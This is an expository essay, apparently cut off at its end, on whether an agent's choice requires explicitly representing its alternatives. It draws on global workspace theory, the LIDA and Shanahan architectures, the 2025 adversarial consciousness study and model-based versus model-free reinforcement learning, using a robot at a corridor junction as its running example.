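# Does choosing require explicit representation of alternatives? Conscious, planned and implicit choice in artificial agents

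## Choosing, alternatives and explicit representation

Whether an agent can choose without explicitly representing its alternatives is a question for both the philosophy of action and artificial intelligence. In the broad sense common in computer science, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a thermostat or a chess program. Some agents list their possible moves, predict what would follow from each and compare the results. Others go straight from what they sense to what they do. Most people would say that the first kind chooses, but many would hesitate about the second. The question matters more now that so many artificial agents run on neural networks, which are large webs of simple numerical units that training adjusts. Nobody writes a list of alternatives into such a network, and it is often unclear whether training has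 produced one.

A robot at a corridor junction will serve as the example throughout. The left branch leads to a charger, worth 10 to the robot, and the right branch leads to a tool, worth 4. The robot turns left, and the question is whether it chose to.

### Having alternatives and representing them

An alternative, or option, is a course of action open to an agent in a situation. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, explains "open" by comparing a hiker at a junction with someone who has fallen out of a helicopter. The falling person will hit the ground whatever they believe or want, while the path the hiker takes depends on the hiker's beliefs and desires. Roughly, an act is open to an agent if some possible change in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to a decision that brings the act about. This definition doesn't require a gap in the chain of causes. Schwarz points out that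 people who build artificial agents routinely use decision theory while assuming that the machine's design and inputs determine what it will do.

The alternatives an agent represents can include some it does not have and omit some it does. In Schwarz's example, an agent believes her options are A and B, but they are really A and C. Both B and C would serve her better than A. It would be odd to call her irrational for not doing C, which she does not know about, and just as odd to tell her to do B, which she cannot do. The robot could be in the same position if its map showed a bricked-up corridor on the right as open but did not show a door straight ahead that it could push open.

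The representation also has to fit what the agent knows. Schwarz imagines someone eating a berry that is a blueberry but might, for all they know, be a poisonous tutsan berry. If they represent the option as "eat a blueberry", their calculation leaves out the risk of poison. Schwarz's solution is to let the objects of deliberation be bare option markers that do not transparently describe anything, so long as each available decision has one. For the robot, two internal labels L and R might be enough. Requiring an agent to represent its alternatives explicitly therefore does not necessarily require it to have pictures or sentences about them.

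### Choosing, picking and reflexes

James McAdam defined choice as requiring alternatives and an outcome that favours one of them to the exclusion of the other (quoted in Champagne, *Don't Be an Ass*, 2015). On that definition, a coin toss between two soup cans yields a choice. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser defined choosing more narrowly in "Picking and Choosing" (1977). For them, an agent chooses when the act is "determined by the differences in one's preferences" over the alternatives (quoted in Sunstein, *Picking vs. Choosing*). An agent who is indifferent between the alternatives and takes one anyway merely picks.

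In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit illustrates picking with the offer of one sweet from a bowl of identical ones. She adds that the alternatives need not be trivial, as long as the reasons on each side balance. Our robot would have to pick if both corridors ended in a charger worth 10. On the narrower definition, a choice is the selection of one alternative because of something that favours it. This definition is the useful one for a dispute about representation, because it makes how the agent comes to act matter.

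Reflexes fall outside the definition for a different reason, which is that they involve no weighing of alternatives. Examples are a thermostat turning on the heat below a set temperature and a person snatching a hand from a hot pan. Holton (2009) makes this point in *Free Will V*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, where he says that in habitual and instinctive action the question of what to do normally has not come up.

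Holton notes that people often choose even when they cannot work out which option is best in the time they have. Firefighters, nurses who care for newborns and missile operators learn to make good choices with little insight into how they do it. Holton does not count this as picking, since the agent does not know the process to be random and very often it is not. He accepts that some of these experts may have an unconscious belief about which option is best, but others may have only a disposition in favour of an option, too poorly connected with their other beliefs to count as a belief. If Holton is right, "because of something that favours it" cannot simply mean "because the agent has judged it best".

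Choosing and picking can look the same from the outside. In *Normal Rationality*, a review of Ullmann-Margalit's collected papers, Pettigrew describes a shopper who always takes the left-hand can of soup. The shopper has settled on this rule for breaking ties because they are indifferent among the cans.

Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, produced the same ambiguity in a laboratory. Eighteen people saw the names of two non-profit organisations and pressed a left or right key. In deliberate blocks, the key press decided which organisation would get $1,000. In arbitrary blocks, each organisation got $500 whatever the person pressed. The displays and movements were the same in both, but people took 2.33 seconds on average in deliberate blocks and 0.99 seconds in arbitrary ones. Their presses agreed with their own earlier ratings 91% of the time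 in deliberate blocks and 52%, about chance, in arbitrary ones. Scalp electrodes showed that the readiness potential, a slow build-up of negative voltage before a movement, preceded arbitrary presses and was largely missing before deliberate ones. This difference was clearest on average. When each person was analysed separately, 14 of the 18 had a significant downward slope before arbitrary presses, and 5 still had one before deliberate presses. The experiment therefore does not provide a test for classifying individual acts, but it gives good reason to think that the same key press can result from different internal processes.

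### What "explicit" can mean

An explicit representation is an internal state that stands for one particular thing and that other processes can use directly. Writers on the subject mean at least three things by "directly".

David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist, proposed in 1990 that explicitness depends on how quickly a system can get at information and use it. The expression "17 × 23" equals 391, but a reader has to multiply to find that out, whereas the numeral "391" gives the number immediately. Similarly, a robot might have to search a stored floor plan for a long time to find that the left corridor ends at the charger, or it might store the entry "left: charger". On Kirsh's account, only the entry makes the destination explicit. Explicitness in this sense comes in degrees and depends on the reader, because a step that is slow for one system may be immediate for another.

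Information might be instantly usable by one process but unavailable to all the others. The philosopher Andy Clark therefore added a second dimension, alongside ease of use, which is the variety of ways a system can use the information. If the entry "left: charger" can steer the wheels but is unavailable to the battery manager, the memory or a module that plans tomorrow's route, it scores high on ease and low on variety.

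Psychologists often use "explicit" differently, to describe knowledge that a person can report or is conscious of. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, which reviews Kirsh's and Clark's proposals, argues for distinguishing this sense from the explicitness of a representation. The visual system processes much information that never becomes conscious, and some of it may be held in definite internal states. Report and consciousness can also occur separately. A robot that prints "turning left to reach the charger" has reported its alternative, but whether it is conscious remains an open question.

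Steiner also objects to the other two senses, arguing that ease and variety of use describe what a system can do with a representation and say too little about the representation itself. They exclude information inside a sealed-off module even when that information is present and functioning. They also blur the difference between information that a system could call up and information that is active now. Steiner proposes instead that a system explicitly represents a content when a distinct structure occurs in it with the function of carrying that content. The objection about sealed modules seems fair about representation in general. But use matters for choice, because an alternative that nothing can compare or act on does not help the agent to select.

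Alternatives can be explicit without each having its own place in the machine. In a distributed representation, many units together carry one content, and the same units also carry others. Suppose the robot has three units, and the pattern (1, 1, 0) stands for going left while (1, 0, 1) stands for going right. Both patterns switch on the first unit, but any process can tell them apart in one step by subtracting the third number from the second, which gives 1 for left and −1 for right. The alternatives are therefore explicit in Kirsh's sense, and also in Clark's if five processes have connections to the three units. A diagram in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) has the same feature on a larger scale, with the shared content that guides a decision linking modules in distant parts of the brain. That content may itself consist of distributed representations.

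Steiner counts distributed patterns as explicit unless they overlap totally, meaning that exactly the same physical resources store several contents at once. The standard example of total overlap is connection weights, the numbers that fix how strongly one unit of a network influences another. A network's weights may jointly store what it has learned about a thousand junctions, with no part of them representing any particular corridor. Such information can still shape behaviour, and this is a clear case of implicit processing because the behaviour fits the alternatives although no separate, reusable state exists for each.

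### Four ways to build the junction robot

An engineer could get the robot to turn left in at least four ways.

- The first robot has a fixed rule: at this junction, go left. Its camera recognises the junction and the rule sets the wheels. Neither the 10 nor the 4 appears anywhere in it. A rule that maps a situation directly to an action is a policy, and in practice it is often a trained network.
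- The second robot stores a number for each direction, 10 for left and 4 for right, and takes the direction with the larger number. These numbers are action values, estimates of how much reward an action will bring, which the robot might have built up over earlier trips. It holds no information about what lies down either corridor.
- The third robot is a planner. It predicts that left leads to the charger and right to the tool, looks up what the charger and the tool are worth, and compares 10 with 4.
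- The fourth robot plans in the same way and also shares its predictions with all its other processes at once, through a common store of limited capacity known as a global workspace.

*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) summarises a classification by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that covers part of this range. A simple reflex agent follows rules that link conditions to actions, a goal-based agent uses a model of its environment to predict whether an action would reach a goal, and a utility-based agent also scores the outcomes. The robot with the fixed rule is a simple reflex agent, and both planners are utility-based. The robot with stored values falls between these two types and fits neither well, because it compares scores without modelling outcomes.

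It is also hard to say quickly whether the robot with stored numbers chooses. If someone changed its number for left from 10 to 3, it would turn right, so its turn depends on something that favours one direction over the other. The two directions are explicit to a degree, because each has its own number ready for use, but the robot does not represent where they lead. The robot that follows a fixed rule has no such number to change. If we treat stored numbers as a rough stand-in for beliefs and desires, Schwarz's account of options even casts doubt on whether the rule-following robot has the alternative of going right, although the corridor is clear and its wheels could take it there.

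All four robots turn left every time. A fifth robot that was indifferent between the corridors and broke ties to the left would do the same. An observer cannot identify the robot from its turns at a familiar junction, however many are recorded. To find out, the observer has to change the situation, for instance by breaking the charger, or look inside the robot.

Inspecting a system's internals can also mislead, as the fourth robot shows. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) interpret global workspace theory as a claim about whether other processes use the shared content. Building a shared channel does not guarantee that they do. In their example, a network has to answer "Where is the football?" One module has information on who holds each object, and another has information on where each person is. The first module might send the holder's name for the second to look up,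 or it might already have the answer and send that for the second to pass on. The network answers correctly in both cases, and cutting the channel makes it fail in both.

He and Wu distinguish the possibilities by swapping in a message from a different story. In the original story, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the other story, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. After the swap, a module that ignores the message outputs "room", one that passes on a finished answer outputs "kitchen", and one that combines the message with its own knowledge outputs "hospital". Trained networks did all three. One left its shared channel nearly unused, and of two that differed only in their training data, one passed answers on and the other combined the message with its own knowledge. Likewise, the fourth junction robot could send its predictions to a battery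 manager that never uses them, and it would then differ from the third in little but its wiring.

### Two forms of the thesis

The claim that choice requires explicit representation of alternatives can mean that an agent without it cannot choose at all, or only that it cannot choose well in new situations. The two readings are easy to confuse because a planner that represents its alternatives explicitly meets both requirements.

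Adlam and colleagues come close to the stronger claim, about agency in general. They require an agent to build a model of the world, to use the model to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions, and to be able to carry out reliably the action with the highest expected utility. In their account a deliberating agent copies its model once for each possible action and runs the action in the copy. The expected utility of action *i* is then

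$$E_i = \sum_j p^i_j\, U^i_j,$$

where $p^i_j$ is the probability of outcome *j* given that action and $U^i_j$ is how much the agent values that outcome. Suppose you are wondering whether to walk to work, with a 0.8 chance of rain. Getting wet counts −10 and exercise +5, so walking is worth −5 in the rain and +5 in the dry. Its expected utility is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, and you should take the bus if the bus scores higher. One copy of the model for each action is about as explicit as alternatives can get. But Adlam and colleagues say openly that other notions of agency exist and that they have picked out the kind people show in everyday deliberation. Their conditions describe that kind well. They do not establish that a system which fails them, such as the robot with stored values, never chooses.

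Adlam and colleagues support the weaker claim with an argument that does not rest on a definition. An agent that looks up the best action for every situation in a table needs an entry for every combination of circumstances. With 30 features that can each be present or absent, the table would already need more than a billion entries. In a situation outside the table, the agent can only interpolate crudely from the entries it has, which fails when circumstances interact in unexpected ways. They conclude that to do well across many situations, a system must contain something that predicts how each action would turn out.

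That is a strong case against lookup tables, but it does not show that choosing requires explicit representation of alternatives. They accept that a trained neural network may come to contain, in effect, a model of its environment, and that in ordinary, non-quantum systems the difference between modelling and matching new cases to old ones is a matter of degree. The predictive information could therefore be spread through a network's weights, where it would count as implicit on Steiner's criterion. It takes a further argument to show that an agent that needs this information also needs a separate, reusable state for each alternative.

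Either form can also be true while the other is false. The robot with stored values may be choosing, but choosing badly once the corridors change. It is also possible that a trained policy handles new corridors well and still isn't choosing, because it doesn't explicitly represent any alternatives. Experiments on how well agents perform are relevant to the weaker claim, but they cannot settle the stronger one unless someone also shows why performance, or the mechanism behind it, should decide what counts as a choice.

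Defenders of the workspace view hold that an agent properly chooses when its alternatives are available to many of its processes at once. Others accept that good choice requires planning but deny that the planning must be conscious or widely shared. A third group holds that a system can choose, and even choose well, through implicit processing, and asks where the options on any explicit list came from. Still others think a selection is the agent's own choice because of how it connects with the agent's reasons, not because of the format of the alternatives.

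## The case for a global workspace

The workspace view of choice grew out of a theory of human consciousness. The psychologist Bernard Baars set out the theory in *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988), which already included a chapter on voluntary action. *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2001) turned it into a framework for studying the brain. Other researchers have used it to design software agents and robots. In these systems, unlike in a brain, one can see exactly where the alternatives are and how the agent selects one.

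### From specialists to broadcast

Baars started from the fact that a mind does many things at once. Separate processes recognise faces, keep track of the body's position, retrieve memories and prepare movements, and most of this work never becomes conscious. A junction robot built this way might have separate processes for vision, its map, the battery, the wheels and safety rules. Each process is specialised, and none has access to all of the others' results.

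Specialists whose outputs fit together form temporary coalitions, which compete. Dehaene (2026) states in lecture slides for the Collège de France that only one coalition at a time sends its outputs to the workspace. In *Global workspace dynamics*, Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013) estimate that a conscious moment holds between one and four unrelated items and that a broadcast lasts 100 to 200 milliseconds. They acknowledge that nobody has yet satisfactorily explained why the capacity is so small. They suggest that simultaneous broadcasts would interfere with each other, so the small capacity may be a consequence of broadcasting to every specialist.

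In Dehaene's version, the winning content sets off an ignition, a late burst of amplification in which activity spreads across distant areas of the brain, especially the prefrontal cortex. The workspace then broadcasts the content to all the specialists, and whether each one responds depends on the information it already holds. Baars and colleagues compare the broadcast to a fire alarm, which has to sound everywhere because nobody can know in advance who will need to act on it. Information also flows into the workspace, which combines input from many competing and cooperating networks (Baars and Franklin, 2003).

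According to the theory, information is conscious when the workspace broadcasts it. Philosophers call information access conscious if it is available for report, reasoning and control of action, whether or not it feels like anything. A machine with a workspace could have access consciousness, and the designers of the agents described below claim no more than that.

### Why a new situation calls for a workspace

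At a familiar junction our robot needs none of this, because it has a ready response. But suppose there is a yellow cone in the left corridor. The vision process has detected the cone but has no record of what cones mean. The memory process links cones with wet floors, the wheel controller has data on how badly the wheels slip on wet floors, and the battery process has a reading of 15%. Whether to go left depends on all four pieces of information, and no single process has them all.

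An engineer who had foreseen the cone could have wired vision directly to the wheel controller, but would have to foresee every other case too. With 100 specialists, there are 4,950 possible pairs to consider. A broadcast needs only one connection between each specialist and the shared channel, and it works even when nobody predicted which specialist would matter.

Shanahan (2006), in *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace*, connects the global workspace with what philosophers call the frame problem, which is that an agent in an open-ended situation cannot go through everything it knows to find what bears on its decision. In a workspace architecture, specialist processes all work on the broadcast content in parallel, each with its own information, and competition lets only the most relevant results through. Shanahan argues that this separates relevant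 from irrelevant information without an impossible amount of computation.

Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011), in *Consciousness and Ethics*, apply the argument to decisions. They describe Wallach's hypothesis that consciousness evolved partly because it helped animals in ambiguous situations, where no instinct or learned habit takes over. For example, an animal sees a distant predator, but the sight triggers neither fight nor flight. If the animal keeps attending, it may notice that the predator has just eaten or is about to sleep. It can then go back to feeding its young and look up from time to time, a new response that neither instinct contained. The abstract of *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* similarly lists novel combinations of operations among the tasks that require consciousness, along with holding information durably and spontaneously generating intentional behaviour.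 The philosopher Neil Levy has extended the argument to moral responsibility.

If the argument works, it supports the weaker claim that an agent without a workspace will choose badly in new situations. It doesn't rule out that the robot is choosing when it turns left at a junction it knows. Even the weaker claim depends on how hard it is to predict which specialists will be relevant. If two known processes hold all the relevant information, a direct link between them is enough.

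The argument also justifies the sharing better than the bottleneck. If broadcasts in the brain interfere with each other, that limit may be specific to brains, and an engineer might build a channel that carries ten messages at once. The robot must settle on one action because it has only one set of wheels, but the bottleneck this requires is at the point of action, which could come after any amount of sharing.

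### One cycle or many

The most detailed workspace account of deciding comes from Stan Franklin's research group at the University of Memphis. The group built an agent, IDA, that found new postings for US sailors finishing their tours of duty. In *"Conscious" Software Agents*, Franklin wrote that IDA could deliberate much as people do and make voluntary choices, but he left open whether it was sentient. The group then extended IDA into LIDA, a general model of human cognition with several kinds of learning. *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* (Wallach, Franklin and Allen, 2010) explains how LIDA decides.

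LIDA works in cycles. Each takes about 300 milliseconds, but cycles overlap, and the model's designers suppose that people get through five to ten a second. A cycle has five steps:

1. The agent recognises what is in front of it, retrieves associated memories and assembles a model of the situation.
2. Small programs called attention codelets look for particular kinds of content in the model and form coalitions around what they find.
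3. The strongest coalition wins, and the agent broadcasts its content.
4. The broadcast reaches a memory for actions. This memory contains templates, each of which links an action to a context and an expected result. Templates whose context matches the broadcast become candidates.
5. An action-selection mechanism picks one candidate, and the agent carries it out.

For the junction robot, the broadcast might be "charger on the left, battery low", which describes the situation. The candidate actions come up only afterwards, and the agent selects among them unconsciously, outside the workspace. Each candidate is a distinct structure with its own context, expected result and activation, so the alternatives are explicit by Steiner's criterion even though they are not in the broadcast.

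Wallach and colleagues call this consciously mediated action selection and contrast it with volitional decision-making, which takes many cycles. Their example is a drive to the airport. Planning the route is volitional and may take seconds or much longer. Turning left at the correct crossing takes one cycle. The driver has to be conscious of the street name, but the choice to turn is most likely unconscious. Small steering corrections usually don't depend on the broadcast. If another car cuts in, an alarm mechanism bypasses the workspace and selects a response in under 50 milliseconds, so the driver may already be braking when they become conscious of the danger.

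On this account, almost all human decisions take one cycle, including those with a moral side. Wallach and colleagues later called such selections "judgments" and counted them as part of an agent's system for making moral decisions. For one-cycle choices, LIDA requires only that the broadcast supply information the agent uses to select. Its designers are therefore not committed to the strong thesis that an agent chooses only when its alternatives are in the workspace.

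### Proposers, objectors and a timer

Deliberation usually begins when a situation is new or looks new, because the agent is unlikely to find a suitable response within one cycle. LIDA's method of deliberating comes from the psychologist William James, who in 1890 described voluntary action as the outcome of a contest between ideas. Wallach and colleagues illustrate it with a thirsty person who thinks of orange juice but objects that it's too sweet. The person then considers a beer, but it's too early in the day. Orange juice comes up again because it's more nutritious, and when no further objection comes to mind, the person drinks it. Baars had already built James's theory into the workspace framework. *Why volition is a foundation issue for psychology* proposes a version in which a conscious image of a goal activates unconscious plans and automatic routines, which shape the act.

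In LIDA, attention codelets fill the roles in this contest. A proposer brings a possible action into the broadcast, an objector brings in a consideration against it, and a supporter brings in one in its favour. These considerations may come from memory. In another example, an employee thinks of copying the company's Photoshop software onto a home computer. An association between copying and stealing retrieves the rule against stealing, and an objector turns this into the thought that copying the program would be theft. The proposal itself cued the rule, so the employee did not have to list the relevant rules.

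A timer determines when the deliberation ends. It starts when a proposal is broadcast. An objection stops and resets it, while a supporting consideration or a new proposal restarts it. If the timer runs out, the proposed action goes to the selection mechanism with a high activation, and the agent will carry it out unless a crisis intervenes.

Such an agent could alternate endlessly between a proposal and an objection. To prevent this, the designers shorten the timer a little at each restart and lower the activation of a proposer, objector or supporter each time its content is broadcast. They also planned, but had not implemented, a supervising process that would pick an alternative once a deliberation had gone on long enough.

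The following example, with invented numbers, shows how fading activation can settle a decision. The junction robot sees the yellow cone, and a proposer brings up "go left to the charger", whose activation starts at 0.8 and falls by 0.1 a round. An objector responds with "the floor may be wet", whose activation starts at 0.7 and falls by 0.2 a round. An item needs an activation of at least 0.4 to be broadcast. This threshold stands in for competition from everything else the robot might attend to.

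The second version has no cone, but a child is sitting in the left corridor and the robot has a strong rule against driving close to children. This rule starts at 1.0 and falls by only 0.05 a round.

| Round | Proposal: go left | Objection: wet floor | Prohibition: child in corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 (silent) | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.5 | – | 0.85 |
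| 5 | 0.4 | – | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.3 (lapses) | – | 0.75 |

In the cone case, the objection resets the timer in rounds one and two. By round three the objection has fallen to 0.3 and cannot reach the broadcast, so the timer runs out and the robot goes left. In the child case, the prohibition resets the timer in the first five rounds. The proposal only just reaches the broadcast in round five, and it lapses in round six. At two broadcasts a round and five to ten cycles a second, the five full rounds would take between one and two seconds.

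Wallach and colleagues expect that a strong objection will then force the agent to find a more creative proposal that accommodates it. For example, the robot might wait for the child to leave. They attribute the strength of prohibitions, such as the one against killing, to links with feelings such as shame or fear, which give the prohibitions a high activation.

In the cone example, the robot goes left without finding out whether the floor is wet. The objection faded because the robot had already broadcast it twice without an answer. If the objection had lost 0.05 a round instead of 0.2, it would still have been at 0.45 in round six, and the proposal would have lapsed. A good outcome therefore depends on activations matching the importance of the considerations, which broadcasting alone does not ensure. The designers concede that fading, deadlines and other concerns can push an agent into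 an inadequate response, and that a contest between urges could take the same form. They call the process deliberation only when the competing elements correspond to reasons. This condition concerns what the elements are and how they arise, so a system could have all the proposers and timers and still fail it.

When the same response has repeatedly met no objection, LIDA stores it and can then select it in a single cycle, without deliberating again. In the Photoshop case, a rule against copying unlicensed software may become so well established that the idea of copying it no longer comes up. Wallach and colleagues hold that the agent must have approved such an action through deliberation at least once before it can learn to select it in one cycle. If so, the quality of a quick choice made without the alternatives in the workspace may still depend on an earlier choice for which they were present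 there.

### Rehearsing an action before releasing it

In LIDA, an objection to an action can come from a stored rule, without any prediction of the action's outcome. Its designers also sketch how an agent could imagine outcomes, as an architect might mentally try out floor plans to save the trees on a wooded plot. Shanahan had already built a small system that does something similar.

Shanahan's controller was a network of almost 40,000 artificial neurons that steered a simulated two-wheeled robot. The robot stood among a green, a red and a blue cylinder, and its camera covered only the one straight ahead. A training script had given the network two responses to the green cylinder, a stronger tendency to rotate right and a weaker one to rotate left. The script had also trained the network to associate rotating right with the red cylinder coming into view, rotating left with the blue one,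 red with punishment, and blue with reward.

With only these tendencies, the robot would have turned right at once. But the controller vetoes every action until its salience, a measure of how strongly the system currently favours it, passes a threshold. In a typical run, the robot saw the green cylinder and turning right became the most salient action, but the veto held it back. The system broadcast the image of the green cylinder to areas that stored associations, and an image of the red cylinder replaced it in the workspace. "Punish" neurons became active, the salience of turning right fell, and turning left became the most salient action. The system then reloaded the green image, and this time an image of the blue cylinder followed. "Reward" neurons pushed the salience of turning left past the threshold, and the robot turned left. The episode took 23 update cycles, or about 17 seconds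 on a computer of the time.

This is close to the fourth junction robot, the planner that shares its predictions. It shows that a workspace can support planning and that an imagined outcome can overrule a habit. But the run compared a robot that rehearses only with one that reacts, so it can't show whether the broadcast contributed anything beyond the prediction. That would require comparing rehearsal with and without a broadcast. According to the theory, a workspace is needed to bring together scattered knowledge, but this robot had little of it, with only three cylinders and associations supplied in advance.

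### Alternatives arrive one at a time

In both designs the alternatives compete outside the workspace. Shanahan's network had two candidate actions at the same moment, turning right and turning left, each in its own motor area and with its own salience. An image of where the leading action would take the robot entered the workspace, first the red cylinder and about twelve cycles later the blue one. A LIDA agent may have several proposers active at once, but it broadcasts their output one item at a time: a proposal, then perhaps an objection, then perhaps another proposal.

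LIDA can keep several imagined plans in a short-term memory that its designers also call the workspace, although the contents of this memory are preconscious until a coalition carries some of them into the broadcast. Its designers cite the philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman, who wrote that a purely reactive system cannot "explicitly construct representations of alternative possible actions" and evaluate them before acting. LIDA does both when it deliberates, but much of the construction happens in this preconscious memory.

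The theory therefore does not require an agent to have all its alternatives in the workspace at once. A workspace holds only one to four items, so it could rarely fit them all. An agent may even make a volitional decision with only one alternative in the broadcast, because Wallach and colleagues allow it to act quickly on a single proposal that meets no objection. Suppose "go right to the tool" came up first at the junction and met no objection. The robot would go right for a reward of 4 without comparing it with the reward of 10 on the left. A planner that scored both corridors would do better, even without a workspace.

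Shanahan lists related drawbacks. His system can deal with alternatives only by letting them compete in parallel and by exploring them "at different times". It ignores large parts of the space of possible plans, whereas a conventional planning program can typically search the whole space. It can also return to an earlier branch only crudely.

The workspace adds variety of use, Clark's second dimension of explicitness. While an alternative is being broadcast, any specialist process can contribute a consideration for or against it, even if no programmer thought to connect the two. But the workspace broadcasts only one alternative at a time, and the agent depends on unconscious processes to bring the right ones into it.

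### What the designers concede

Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that little of this existed when they wrote. IDA and parts of LIDA were running, but "neither LIDA nor any other AGI has been fully implemented" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, can handle a broad range of tasks). They could not know whether the design would scale to complex environments with many other agents. Their case for it therefore rests mostly on how the parts ought to work together. Later evidence is less speculative. Researchers have since trained small agents with a workspace, and in 2026 Anthropic reported a workspace-like structure in its language model Claude.

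They also accept that artificial agents without consciousness can make moral decisions in many situations by applying rules to the available information. For example, a robot with a rule against driving near children can stop without a workspace. In their view, consciousness becomes much more central in complex environments, where an agent must also recognise that a situation raises a moral question, pick out the essential information, judge whether it knows enough and work out what others intend, all in the time available. This claim is about choosing well in hard cases, and it is compatible with simpler agents making choices.

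### The 2025 test

Much of LIDA's credibility rests on evidence that human brains have a workspace. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports the most ambitious test of that idea so far. The test pitted workspace theory against integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how much a network, as an irreducible whole, influences itself. Supporters of the two theories agreed in advance on predictions and on what would count as failure. Researchers committed to neither theory, known as the Cogitate Consortium, then ran the experiments.

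The study included 256 people, who looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Some lay in a brain scanner, some sat under magnetic sensors, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull. Workspace theorists had predicted that the prefrontal cortex would carry information about what people saw. They also predicted that it would ignite briefly when a picture appeared and again when the picture vanished, because conscious experience changes at both moments.

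The first prediction held in part. From the prefrontal electrodes, a computer could tell faces from objects with about 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. People plainly saw which particular object or face was shown and which way each face was turned, but the team found no prefrontal trace of the particular object or face. Only the magnetic recordings picked up a face's direction in the prefrontal cortex, with 35% accuracy against 33% for guessing, and that signal may have leaked from areas further back.

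The prediction of two ignitions, one when a picture appeared and one when it disappeared, did worse. The prefrontal cortex responded strongly when pictures appeared, but in the main analysis none of the 655 electrodes there showed the predicted response at both times. A more permissive search found one electrode that responded at both times, but earlier than predicted.

A third prediction concerned synchrony between distant brain areas. The agreed measure supported neither theory, although an exploratory measure fitted the workspace account. Integrated information theory also failed a central test, because researchers did not find the sustained synchrony it requires at the back of the brain. Ferrante and colleagues declined to give a verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

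Workspace theorists replied in *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*. They point out that ignition did occur in the predicted period after a picture appeared, however long the picture stayed and even when it was irrelevant to the task. They also object that every picture was clearly visible, so the study could not compare conscious with non-conscious processing, and their most central predictions are about that contrast.

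The objection is fair, but it does not explain the lack of a prefrontal response when the pictures vanished. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that insensitive methods cannot be the reason, since the same sites had responded strongly when the pictures appeared. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) set out a plan to test the two theories again, in monkeys and mice.

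Participants in the 2025 study watched for targets and did not have to choose between courses of action. The study also tested claims about where and when the brain handles conscious content. Ferrante and colleagues note that a theorist could revise those claims and keep the computational core. The argument from new situations belongs to that core and would apply equally to a robot with no prefrontal cortex.

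The finding about fine detail still matters for that argument. If people consciously see which way a face is turned but the prefrontal cortex does not carry this information, then either the brain broadcasts it by another route or some conscious contents are never broadcast. In the second case, an agent could be conscious of an alternative that most of its processes cannot use. The case for a workspace would then support sharing information among processes, but would give no separate reason to require consciousness.

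## The case for planning without consciousness

A planner needs much less than a workspace. It has to predict where each alternative leads, put a value on each prediction and compare the values. One component can do all of this while the rest of the machine has no access to its work. In Clark's terms, the planner's alternatives must be easy to use but don't need a variety of uses. On the planning view, an agent that selects this way is choosing, even if it can't report its alternatives and isn't aware of anything. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes a definition of this type, in which the essential property of an agent, natural or artificial, is the ability to build "counterfactual models" of the outcomes of its actions.

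Among the junction robots, this view draws the line between the robot with stored values and the planner.

### "Could" as a label in a search

In *Possibility and Could-ness*, the AI researcher Yudkowsky (2008) starts from the simple planning programs of early artificial intelligence. Such a program has a starting state, a goal state and a set of actions that turn one state into another. Using a method called forward chaining, it applies the actions to the starting state, labels every resulting state "reachable", and then applies the actions to those states. If San Francisco is reachable from San Jose, and Berkeley from San Francisco, then Berkeley is reachable from San Jose. When the goal is labelled reachable, the program has a plan. The actions are labelled reachable from the outset, because otherwise the program would have nothing to search.

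Yudkowsky suggests that human brains run an instinctive algorithm of this kind, and that from the inside the label feels like being able to do something. "I could reach the charger" means that some chain of actions would get me there if I carried it out. This can be true even if I certainly won't do it, just as a person who would never jump off a cliff can truthfully say that they could. In a reply to readers, Yudkowsky adds that choosing does not require that a different choice was physically possible.

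On this account, choosing requires a process that supposes several different outputs and works out the consequences of each, as the junction planner does. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* points to a puzzle. A deterministic procedure in a deterministic world will select exactly one action, so it is unclear what "would happen" if it selected another. For corridors, a map gives a good enough answer, because what lies at the end of a corridor does not depend on whether the robot goes there.

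Yudkowsky also writes that no decision algorithm can work by directly outputting the only action it can output. That is true of a search but too strong as a general claim, because the junction robot with the fixed rule does this. An engineer or a training process must have found out that left was better, but could have done so before the robot moved.

An agent need not be able to report any of this computation. In a comment on the post, Michael Vassar distinguishes verbal reasoning, much of which he thinks people make up after the fact, from the "implicit deliberation of neural algorithms". "Implicit" here means unspoken. A search that nobody can report may still have a separate state for each alternative, which would make its alternatives explicit in Steiner's sense.

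### A stored value and a prediction

The robot with stored values is model-free. After each trip, it moves the stored value of the action part of the way towards the reward it has just received:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(R - Q_{\text{old}})$$

Here *Q* is the stored value, *R* is the reward, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the value moves.

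Many actions pay off only later. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains how a model-free system can handle this, using the example of DQN, a program that reached human-level scores on Atari video games. DQN learns from the quantity

$$R + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - Q(s, a),$$

where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the stored value of the action just taken and *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is the stored value of the best action in the new situation. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

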